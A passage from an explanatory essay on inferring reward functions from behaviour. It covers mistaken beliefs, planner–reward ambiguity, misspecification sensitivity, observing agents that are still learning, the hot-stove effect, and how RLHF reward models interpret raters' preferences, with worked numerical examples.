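so q × c must be 1.5. An animal that is certain of the shock would have c = 1.5, and one that thinks it as likely as not would have c = 3. The strange fondness for jumping disappears, and the observer correctly concludes that shocks are bad.

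However, an animal that enjoys jumping and an animal that wrongly expects a shock would both jump at 82% of lights, so an observer could not tell them apart from any record of their responses. The experimenter might distinguish them by holding the animal on the left side for a while without a shock, which should weaken a false belief but not a liking for jumping. But some of Solomon's dogs jumped again after a sheet of glass had kept them in place without a shock. An observer could conclude either that they liked jumping or that their belief was unusually hard to change, and would need to know how dogs revise their beliefs to rule out the second explanation.

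The learner in the example has no world model, so it has no beliefs about shocks. An observer who assumed it had a firm belief would infer a reward of −1.5 for a shock, which has the right sign but the wrong size, since the true reward was −1. If the learner had mistakenly stayed once more before the shock was disconnected, the observer would have inferred −2.5 for the same shock. The inferred reward therefore depends on how training went as well as on how bad the shock is.

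### Separating beliefs from rewards

One way to separate beliefs from rewards is to begin with tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this method for people who misunderstand how a machine or game responds to them. They assumed that a person acts almost optimally given the person's own picture of the world:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

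where the average uses the probabilities that the person believes in, not the real ones. With r known, they searched for the beliefs that made the person's actions most likely. They could then use those beliefs to infer unknown rewards in other tasks.

In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of misguided agents when it assumed their beliefs were accurate, but succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs their method had inferred. They also asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and a program that used these beliefs could help the players steer.

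Even when the rewards are known, many sets of beliefs can fit a player's actions. An observer who sees only one task can explain the actions by supposing that the player expects to reach the target whatever they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, or assumed that beliefs stay fairly close to reality. When the rewards were also unknown, they found that the correct beliefs were usually too difficult to learn.

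To apply this to the jumping animal, a researcher would first have to measure how bad the shock is, perhaps by seeing how much food the animal gives up to prevent a shock that really is coming. If that gave c = 3, a difference of 1.5 between its preferences would mean q = 0.5. Rawat and Rust describe how economists have used the same reasoning on professional tennis players. By assuming that a server wants only to win the game, the economists could infer how the server believes the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning.

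People can also act on incomplete knowledge rather than false beliefs. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realize she can walk through it, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

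Rane and colleagues built mazes with the same structure and compared two programs. One inferred only the walker's reward, while the other also inferred whether the walker knew about the shortcuts. In the hardest case, a walker who didn't know about them reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The reward-only program gave a high probability to the wrong goal, while the program that inferred both reward and knowledge identified the right one. Its task was easier than most observers' because there were only two possible goals and two ways the walker might see the maze. When 100 people watched the same walkers, their judgements were much closer to the results of the program that inferred both.

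The cost of ignoring such differences can be large. If T(s′|s, a) is the real probability of reaching s′ and T̃(s′|s, a) is the probability in the person's simplified picture, Rane and colleagues give the limit

performance gap ≤ (γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²) × max Σ |T(s′|s, a) − T̃(s′|s, a)|

The gap is between policies learned with and without allowing for the person's picture. R_max is the size of the largest reward, the sum runs over next situations, and the maximum is over situations and actions. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor in front is 90, so a total difference of 0.01 in the probabilities could produce a gap of up to 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 9,900. This is a worst case, and the gap in an ordinary situation may be far smaller.

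### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

False beliefs are only one reason people's behaviour may fail to maximise their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider all such reasons together by describing a person with a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, including its biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, such a planner exists, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

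For an animal that always jumps at the light, at least four explanations therefore fit:

- It likes jumping and does what it likes most.
- It dislikes jumping and does what it likes least.
- It has no preferences and jumps automatically.
- It dislikes shocks and wrongly expects one.

Observing behaviour in more settings helps with potential shaping, but it doesn't necessarily help here, because a planner can be irrational in a different way in each setting. Nor can an AI system protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, it falls short under some possible reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

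Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R gives the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the first three explanations on the list, so those three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

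Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost no complexity either. If the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The explanation that a mother loves her children and usually does what is good for them is then about as simple as the explanation that she hates them and systematically does the opposite of what she wants.

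Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the artificial ones. One of their arguments is that a reasonable explanation must specify the exact strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might still rule out some artificial explanations, but it would not rule out the reversed signs. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

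An explanation that looks artificial can also be close to the truth. The learner in the light-and-shock example does jump automatically, from a stored preference that reward no longer affects. An observer who insists on finding a present reward for the jump would be wrong. But it would be just as wrong to conclude that the learner has no preferences, since a shock would still give it a reward of −1.

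### What else an observer can use

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People regularly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. If one assumes that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, one can rule out the explanation that the mother hates her children. If one assumes that animals seldom care about a movement for its own sake, a fondness for jumping becomes unlikely. Such assumptions seem sensible, but observers can't derive them from behaviour, because rejecting them would not contradict any observation of it.

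Observers also usually have evidence besides the actions they are trying to explain. In the button experiments by Vervliet and Indekeu, participants rated the situation as more dangerous when they could no longer cancel the shock. This suggests that they had been clicking because they were concerned about the shock, not because they enjoyed clicking. But giving a rating is also an action, so the theorem applies to it, and the ratings are evidence only if we assume that people report danger more or less honestly.

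Knowledge of how the agent works can rule out many planners. If prediction errors train a person's actor in roughly the way the evidence suggests, the person does not have a planner that seeks the worst outcome, however short its program is. This is probably the best reason to think the theorem exaggerates the practical difficulty, because nobody has to infer human values from a policy alone. Inferring them still takes judgement, though, as the dispute between Herd and his commenter over heroin shows.

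Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related idea that apparent biases are a good use of limited thinking power in the environments where people evolved. This would limit the possible planners, but they consider it extremely difficult to carry out. It also assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is certainly false.

### How errors in the model become errors in the reward

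Any real observer's model of human behaviour will be only approximately right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error in that model distorts the inferred reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ. The true parameters are θ*, and the observer picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

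Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for actions that can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

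Under stronger assumptions they obtain a guarantee:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy, assumed policy)]

If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. The guarantee requires the data to determine the true reward uniquely, which excludes the ambiguity in Alice's case. It also requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but they report that it holds for many natural biases. In their experiments with grid worlds and *Lunar Lander*, which included data from real players, small errors in the model did not produce large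 errors in the reward.

The condition, as stated, must hold for every situation and every action, so it fails if some reward parameter has no effect on what the agent does in some situation. For example, how bad an animal finds shocks might affect its behaviour when the light comes on but not when it is eating, and then the guarantee would not apply. An observer who overlooks a false belief also makes a large error. Given the true rewards, the model with accurate beliefs predicts that the learner will jump at 50% of lights, but it actually jumps at 82%.

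Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they try to identify exactly which mistaken assumptions each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to small errors. They find that, for a very wide class of models, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount rate or the assumed consequences of actions can make the inferred reward inaccurate.

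Alice's dinners show how an error in the discount rate can do this. Suppose that good health is worth 400 more to her than poor health, and that an observer knows this but thinks γ is 0.91 when it is really 0.9. The observer infers that vegetables have an immediate reward 361.8 lower than ice cream, when the true difference is 357.8, an error of about 1%. But an assistant that planned her meals with the inferred reward and her true discount rate would choose vegetables on only about 14% of evenings, whereas she chooses them on 90%. The more the value of what follows differs between the two choices, the smaller the error in γ needed to reverse the choice, and her behaviour in a single setting puts no limit on that difference.

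Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, and by that standard the observer's result for Alice would look quite accurate. They avoid judging a reward by the behaviour it produces in a new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards. Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. Their result doesn't establish how often IRL would go wrong for a typical person. That depends on the errors observers actually make and on how much the new circumstances differ from the old ones.

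## Inferring reward from a person who is still learning

Alice's settled dinners give an observer the same information every week. The observer might have learned more while she was still finding out what she liked. When Stuart Russell introduced IRL to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could work out a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recall in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. Most later methods nevertheless assumed that the agent had finished learning.

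### How a change in behaviour reveals a reward

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses an example with two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. In the extreme case, each action gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora's reward is +2 for an apple and −2 for a banana, and Omar's is the reverse. Each presses one of two buttons and keeps an estimate for each button, starting at 0. The first press moves the estimate halfway to the reward, and later presses move it by less and less. Both choose by the Boltzmann rule at temperature 1. In the long run the rewards from apples and bananas cancel out, and all the estimates settle at 0. Both people then have the same policy, pressing each button half the time, even though their reward functions are opposites.

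The first two presses already give some evidence of which fruit the person prefers. If the first press is on the left button and produces a banana, Nora's estimate for that button falls to −1, so she presses it again with probability 0.27. Omar's estimate rises to +1, so he presses it again with probability 0.73. An observer who initially gave a 50% probability that the person prefers bananas would raise it to 73% after seeing a second press on the left.

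To make this inference, the observer must see the fruit and know what the person expected. If Nora had expected −6 from the left button, a banana at −2 would have been a pleasant surprise and made her more likely to press the button again. The animal that jumped at the light learned in the same way from a reward of 0.

An observer who sees only a person's choices can still learn something about how bad the worse option is from how long the person keeps trying it. Suppose a newcomer to a town expects a reward of 10 from each of two cafés. Each day she goes to the café with the higher estimate (the first if they tie), then moves that estimate halfway to the reward she gets. The first café gives 6. If the second gives 4, she visits it on days 2 and 5 and then never again. If it gives 0, she visits it only on day 2. In both cases she ends up going to the first café every day, but her return to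 the second on day 5 shows that it gave 4 rather than 0.

Researchers call a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards a bandit problem, after slot machines. Guo and colleagues proved that for two standard learning methods, an observer who knows the method can recover the average rewards from the choices alone, apart from a constant. How accurately depends on how often the learner tried each option. With rewards between 0 and 1, no observer can guarantee an expected error below

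(1/16) × 1/√n

for an option that the learner tries n times on average. That is about 0.03 for four tries and 0.006 for a hundred. Some learners reveal much less. Someone who tries every café equally often for a month and then commits to the best one shows which café she prefers, but her choices contain no information about how much better it is.

### Early work on learning agents

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to try, and the person experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

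A simple robot would choose whatever the person has asked for most often. This works for a person who knows their own preferences and occasionally asks for the wrong thing. But it can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always asks for whatever has been best so far. If the learner's first experience with the best option is unlucky, they ask for something else, the robot provides it, and neither goes back to the best option.

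Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss will never stop returning to bad options. But when every reward is either a win or a loss, a robot can infer the last reward exactly from the option the person asks for next. The study measured regret, the reward missed by not always choosing the best option. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy had a regret of 3.5 with a robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

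Whether the robot helped depended on what it assumed about the learner. When the learner usually picked the best option so far and occasionally picked at random, a robot with a correct model of the learner raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the learner already knew their preferences lowered it by 3.95. All of the learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues say that research on how people really learn is needed.

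In the same year, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagined a visitor who watches a friend learn a board game but can't understand the rules because he doesn't speak the language. The moves that she gives up show him what to avoid. In their model, the learner evaluates her current policy π₁ and moves to a better policy π₂, which is still slightly random. An observer who knows both policies can compute

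r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]

where α sets how random the learner is and KL measures the difference between the two policies in the next situation. The result r̄ equals the true reward apart from potential shaping, so it has the same best policy. In a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.7, while an agent trained on the inferred reward reached the maximum of 5.7. An observer can therefore learn to do better than the person it watched. When the observer had only samples of behaviour, it outscored three of four kinds of learner on average and did slightly worse than the fourth.

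Giles and Chan found that watching a learner can sometimes remove the ambiguity from shaping as well. They built an environment with four reward functions that all lead to the same settled policy. An observer couldn't tell from settled behaviour which one was correct, but could tell from 500 demonstrations by a learner whose choices were not too random. Their result seems to differ from Jacq and colleagues' because of the learner's starting estimates. Shaping changes the correct values of all the actions in a situation by the same amount, so a learner who uses those values behaves as before. Giles and Chan's learner starts with every estimate at 0 and updates only the estimates for actions it tries, so shaping changes how the tried actions compare with the untried ones. An observer who didn't know the starting estimates would lose much of this advantage.

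In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, a learner revealed more than a settled agent when both acted very randomly, but less when both were more consistent. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who treated the learner as settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer who allowed for learning usually did much better, even with one setting of the learning method wrong. Giles and Chan think these results help justify the common practice of letting people get used to a task before researchers start recording them, although the practice also discards the period when a learner may reveal most.

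Later methods infer reward from successive changes in a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the changing policy by grouping neighbouring episodes, which works if the learner changes slowly. It also assumes that the observer knows the learning rate, which would be hard to establish for a person.

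### What an observer can guarantee

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a predictor can guarantee without knowing the learner's exact method. The learner acts for T steps and receives rewards from a fixed function R\*. The predictor sees the learner's situations and actions, but not the rewards, and guesses the reward function at every step. For example, a film service might watch a user who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The predictor succeeds if its total error is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

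They model the learner in two ways. A no-regret learner satisfies

T × max R\*(a) − Σ R\*(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where aₜ is the action at step t and f(T) is sublinear. The condition limits the total loss but leaves open how the learner explores. A Boltzmann learner has an estimate R̂ₜ of the reward function and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)), where a higher β means less randomness. Its estimates must also converge on the truth:

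Σ max |R̂ₜ(a) − R\*(a)| ≤ f(T)

where the maximum is over actions and f is again sublinear. Since β is fixed, this learner keeps choosing worse options now and then, even after it knows how good they are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the predictor's error in three ways. Best-response error is the reward someone would lose by always taking the best action according to the predictor's guess. KL error compares a Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities under the guess with those under R\*. Value error is the distance between the guessed rewards and the true ones.

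A very simple predictor keeps the best-response error low for a no-regret learner. It assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. Anyone who acts on this guess repeats the learner's previous action and incurs the same loss. The first step, when there is nothing to copy, adds at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) = √T and T is 10,000, the total is at most 101, or about 0.01 per step.

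This guess gives thrillers 1 and comedies 0 even if the user likes comedies almost as much, and no method can guarantee a sublinear value error. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who takes the same action at every step. With two genres, a user who watches only thrillers might have rewards of 1 for thrillers and 0 for comedies, or 0.5 for both. She has no regret in either case. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so for one of them the predictor's error must average at least 0.35 per step, no matter how many steps it observes. The same example rules out a general guarantee for the KL error.

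Guo and colleagues could recover rewards from low-regret learners because they assumed that the observer knew the learner's method and that its exploration depended on the rewards. The no-regret condition alone is not enough to recover them, because someone who happens to choose correctly on the first evening and never tries anything else also satisfies it.

For a Boltzmann learner, the predictor can average the learner's choices. If pₜ(a) is the share of earlier steps on which the learner chose a, the guess is

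Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × (ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions) + constant

If β is 1 and the user has watched thrillers on 75 of 100 evenings and comedies on 25, setting the constant to 0 gives inferred rewards of +0.55 for thrillers and −0.55 for comedies. Her behaviour determines only the difference between them, 1.1. The constant sets their sum, which is why the method recovers normalised rewards.

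With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in any action's reward at step t is at most

(1/κₜ) × [(2/β) × √(2 ln(2k(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)]

where k is the number of actions. The first term in the square brackets comes from seeing only a finite number of choices, and the second from the learner's own mistakes. Both shrink with time. But κₜ is the smallest probability of any action, in the record so far or in the learner's eventual policy, so an action that the learner rarely takes can make the limit very loose. The guarantee also starts only after the learner has tried every action at least once.

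Some of the questions remain open:

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response error | Proved: at most 1 + f(T) | Conjecture |
| KL error | Proved: no general sublinear guarantee | Conjecture |
| Value error | Proved: no general sublinear guarantee | Proved for averaging, after every action has occurred |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the same pattern when the situation changes from step to step. The conjectures are less pessimistic than they may sound. Averaging already gives some protection against bad choices, because choosing by the guessed rewards can lose at most 2e if every guess is within e of the true reward. The conjectured limits would be stronger because they would apply from the first step and not depend on κₜ.

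Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the rewards, which may be wrong. They assume that the probability of choosing option a is

q_a = v((μ_a − c)/σ_a)

where μ_a is the learner's estimate, σ_a is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are, it can work out σ_a from how often the learner has tried each option. It can then calculate the difference between two estimates:

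μ₁ − μ₂ = σ₁v⁻¹(q₁) − σ₂v⁻¹(q₂)

Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, the learner chooses the two options with probabilities of 84% and 16%, and its uncertainties are 0.5 and 1. The inverse values are about +1 and −1, so the learner believes that the first option is better by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This estimate becomes unreliable once the learner settles on one option, because the same error in a probability changes the inverse value more when the probability is close to zero. Misjudging 50% as 49% changes it by about 0.03, but misjudging 1.1% as 0.1% changes it by 0.8. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

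### When one bad experience ends the learning

Marta, whose first dog bit her, has the same reward function as Ines, with +2 for stroking a friendly dog and −10 for a bite. If one dog in a hundred bites, the average reward for meeting a dog is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88. Marta estimates it at −5. If she never goes near a dog again, her error stays at 6.88 and adds up to 6.88 × T over T dogs. Her estimate does not converge to the true average, so the result for Boltzmann learners does not apply to her.

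She is not a no-regret learner either. If crossing the road has a reward of 0, she misses out on an average reward of 1.88 each time she crosses. An observer who copied her last action would miss out on the same amount and might conclude that avoiding dogs is best for her.

By contrast, a child who never touches a glowing burner again loses nothing and easily satisfies the no-regret condition. An observer can tell that she is better off not touching it, but not how bad touching it would be. Fujikawa traces the idea, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*, to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. The cat avoids both stoves, although only the hot one would hurt it.

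If Marta were a Boltzmann learner with β = 1, she would still approach about one dog in 149. One friendly dog would raise her estimate to −1.5, and she would then approach 18% of dogs, so her estimate would eventually recover. But after one approach and a hundred crossings, κₜ is at most about 0.01, so the upper limit on the observer's error is at least a hundred times the amount in the square brackets. The guarantee does not apply to someone who has never tried heroin.

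Occasional sampling doesn't always help. With the shock disconnected, the actor-critic learner in the light-and-shock example still stayed at some lights but learned nothing from doing so. An observer who averaged its choices would wrongly infer that it found jumping more rewarding than staying.

### The hot-stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that repeating what has gone well and dropping what has gone badly produces a systematic bias, because people stop collecting information about anything that first looks worse than it is. The bias especially affects risky and unfamiliar options, so people can seem to dislike risk or change even if they have no such preference.

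Suppose each session of an evening class has a reward of +1 or −1, and a person keeps going until the bad sessions outnumber the good ones. If three sessions in four are good, the average reward is +0.5, but a quarter of people will have a bad first session and leave. Including those who leave later, one in three (0.25/0.75) will eventually leave. They leave with a negative estimate of the average reward and attend no more sessions that could correct it. If only one session in four is good, everyone eventually leaves, so nobody keeps an overestimate forever.

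An observer who sees someone leave a class therefore can't be sure that the class is bad. If good and bad classes are equally common, a class that someone has left still has a 25% chance of being good. This is true whether the person left after one session or after seven, because in either case they had exactly one more bad session than good. The observer learns nothing more about the class from how long the person then stays away.

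Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes people persist with poor options. If people left a class only when bad sessions outnumbered good ones by three, just 1 in 27 would ever leave the good class, but people in the bad class would stay for six sessions on average, up from two. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose a disliked option less often without avoiding it completely.

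The same process may affect beliefs about other people. *Hot Stove Effect*, a short summary of this research, describes work on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are: someone who distrusts strangers avoids them and so never finds out that they were reliable. It also cites a study in which company managers who had previously worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks took on less debt and invested less than other managers. An observer might infer that they value safety more, when they may only have had worse luck.

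### Asking, offering trials and modelling the history

The easiest way for an observer to find out more is to ask. Marta can say that a dog bit her and that she has avoided dogs ever since, which tells the observer that twenty years of behaviour come from one experience. But if the observer asks whether she would enjoy a friendly dog, her answer will probably be based on the same estimate of −5 that makes her cross the road.

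A safe trial can provide the missing evidence. In the class example, one free session would permanently win back half of the people who had wrongly left, because three-quarters of them would have a good session and resume, and two-thirds of those would never leave again. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that if a person most often asks for the option with the best average so far, a robot can make the share of bad choices shrink to zero. To do this, it has to keep trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise choose what the person has asked for most. In a version where the robot could either choose or let the person choose, the trained robot first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally used what it had learned.

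Friends and employers already do something similar when they get people to do things they would otherwise avoid. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that learning from others can improve decisions even when most people in the group avoid risk too much.

A robot that overrides someone's choice of desk layout does little harm, but making Marta meet dogs against her will would be more serious. Some trials, such as a first dose of heroin, would also change what the observer is trying to measure. Even a harmless trial adds to a person's history, so if values depend on history as well as on innate reward, the observer may give Marta a new liking for dogs rather than discover one she already had. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot should increase the person's reward.

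An observer who can't run a trial can still model how the person learned from past outcomes. For each candidate reward function, Giles and Chan simulate how a learner with those rewards would have changed after each recorded outcome, then compare the simulated choice probabilities with what the person did. Candidates that predict the real choices better become more probable. The result depends on the assumed learning method. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, several robots with the wrong model of how a person learned did more harm than good, though a robot trained to help one simple kind of learner also helped the other learners that had room to improve.

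For Marta, this method would consider at least two explanations. She might dislike all contact with dogs, or she might dislike only bites and have been bitten by the first dog she met. Both predict that she would avoid dogs after the bite, so her later behaviour does little to distinguish them. The observer would have to rely on what she did before the bite, or on what it knows about people like Ines, whose first dog was friendly.

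## Reward models trained on human judgements, and the policies trained from them

Engineers who train a language model usually know even less about the people whose judgements they use than Marta's observer knows about her. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they see only which of two answers to a prompt each rater preferred. The reward model, and then the policy trained on its scores, can learn about a rater's values only from these recorded choices.

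### From choices to scores

Engineers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score S and assumes that people choose option A over option B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If A scores 1 more than B, people should choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 more, 95%. Engineers fit the network by maximizing the sum of ln P(winner over loser) over all the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Adding the same number to both scores leaves P unchanged, so the choices determine only the differences between scores.

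*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The network is usually a fine-tuned language model, because judging an answer requires understanding it. Early trained reward models scored narrow qualities, such as the usefulness of a summary, but engineers increasingly train general ones that score "goodness" on many kinds of task.

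The formula doesn't specify what the score measures. Much of the research on this question uses short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of written answers. It usually assumes that a clip's score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards during the clip, an assumption Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017. But a rater may also consider what will happen after the clip ends, or whether the agent acted sensibly.

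### A key and a coin

Suppose a rater watches two clips from a game in which a coin is worth 1, opening a chest is worth 5, and a key is worth nothing in itself but is needed to open a chest. Both clips start from the same place. In one the agent picks up a key, and in the other it picks up a coin. The rater expects the agent with the key to open a chest next and expects nothing more from the agent with the coin.

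| What the rater's choice reports | Score of key clip | Score of coin clip | Chance of preferring the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Reward plus expected future reward | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 98% |
| Regret, counted as a loss | 0 | −4 | 98% |

Regret here means how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. Taking the key has zero regret, while taking the coin has a regret of 4, because the agent gets a coin worth 1 instead of a chest worth 5.

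Most people who understood the game would prefer the key. But to explain this preference, an engineer who assumes that choices reflect reward during the clip has to give the key a reward 4 higher than the coin's, so if the coin gets 1, the key gets 5. From comparisons between chests and coins, the engineer would also give the chest 5.

Suppose an agent trained on these rewards has four minutes in a level full of keys and coins. Each key or coin takes a minute to collect, and the only chest is three minutes away. Four keys earn 20 under the fitted rewards, a key and the chest earn 10, and four coins earn 4, so the agent collects keys. These plans are worth 0, 5 and 4 under the true rewards, so the agent has chosen the worst one.

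Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Keys and Chests that also collected keys it could not use, but for a different reason. Its reward was correct, and it learned the wrong goal because keys had always been useful in training. Here the agent pursues exactly the reward the engineers gave it, but they misinterpreted the rater's choice.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret. Let V\*(s) be the reward to expect from situation s under the best possible policy. If chance plays no part, the regret of one step is

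regret = V\*(s) − (r + V\*(s′))

and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. Apart from discounting, this is the prediction error from the stove example with its sign reversed, except that V\* assumes the best policy from then on. So a rater who judges by regret reports something close to how the agent's actions changed its prospects.

In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A two-step clip of it moving towards the goal and one of it moving away both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The clips have regrets of 0 and 4, respectively, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time. In another example, partial return favours a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet over a car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash.

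When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues measure regret by an action's average outcome, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. To test the regret model, they recruited people online to compare clips from a delivery game that gave 50 points for reaching the destination and took away 50 for running into a sheep. The regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that served people's preferences better.

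They also prove that choices based on partial return can fail to determine the best policy, however many comparisons the engineers collect. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step in the game with the goal, so that each step earns 1 instead of losing 1. The agent should now avoid the goal for as long as possible. But two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so a rater who follows partial return makes the same choices as before.

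Another failure involves a choice between a safe 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher reward will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the rater's choices don't show whether the gamble is worthwhile. Choices based on regret do determine which policies are best, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips.

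The regret model, however, requires more of raters because it assumes that they can recognize the best action. This becomes less likely when an AI system knows more about the task than they do. Engineers might also change how people rate, as the title of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests. If training raters or changing the wording of a question can make them follow one preference model rather than another, their labels partly reflect that training or wording.

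### When engineers mistake an advantage for a reward

If raters report regret and engineers treat their choices as reports of reward, the network learns neither quantity the engineers had in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

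where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the best policy. The best action in each situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm, because the best policies stay the same. An agent can still avoid all losses by taking the best action everywhere. This follows because the advantage equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. In the four-minute level, the first key has an advantage of 0. A second key would leave only two minutes, enough for two coins but not for the chest, so its advantage is 0 + 2 − 5 = −3. An agent trained on these advantages takes one key and goes to the chest, whereas a fixed reward of 5 per key made it collect four keys.

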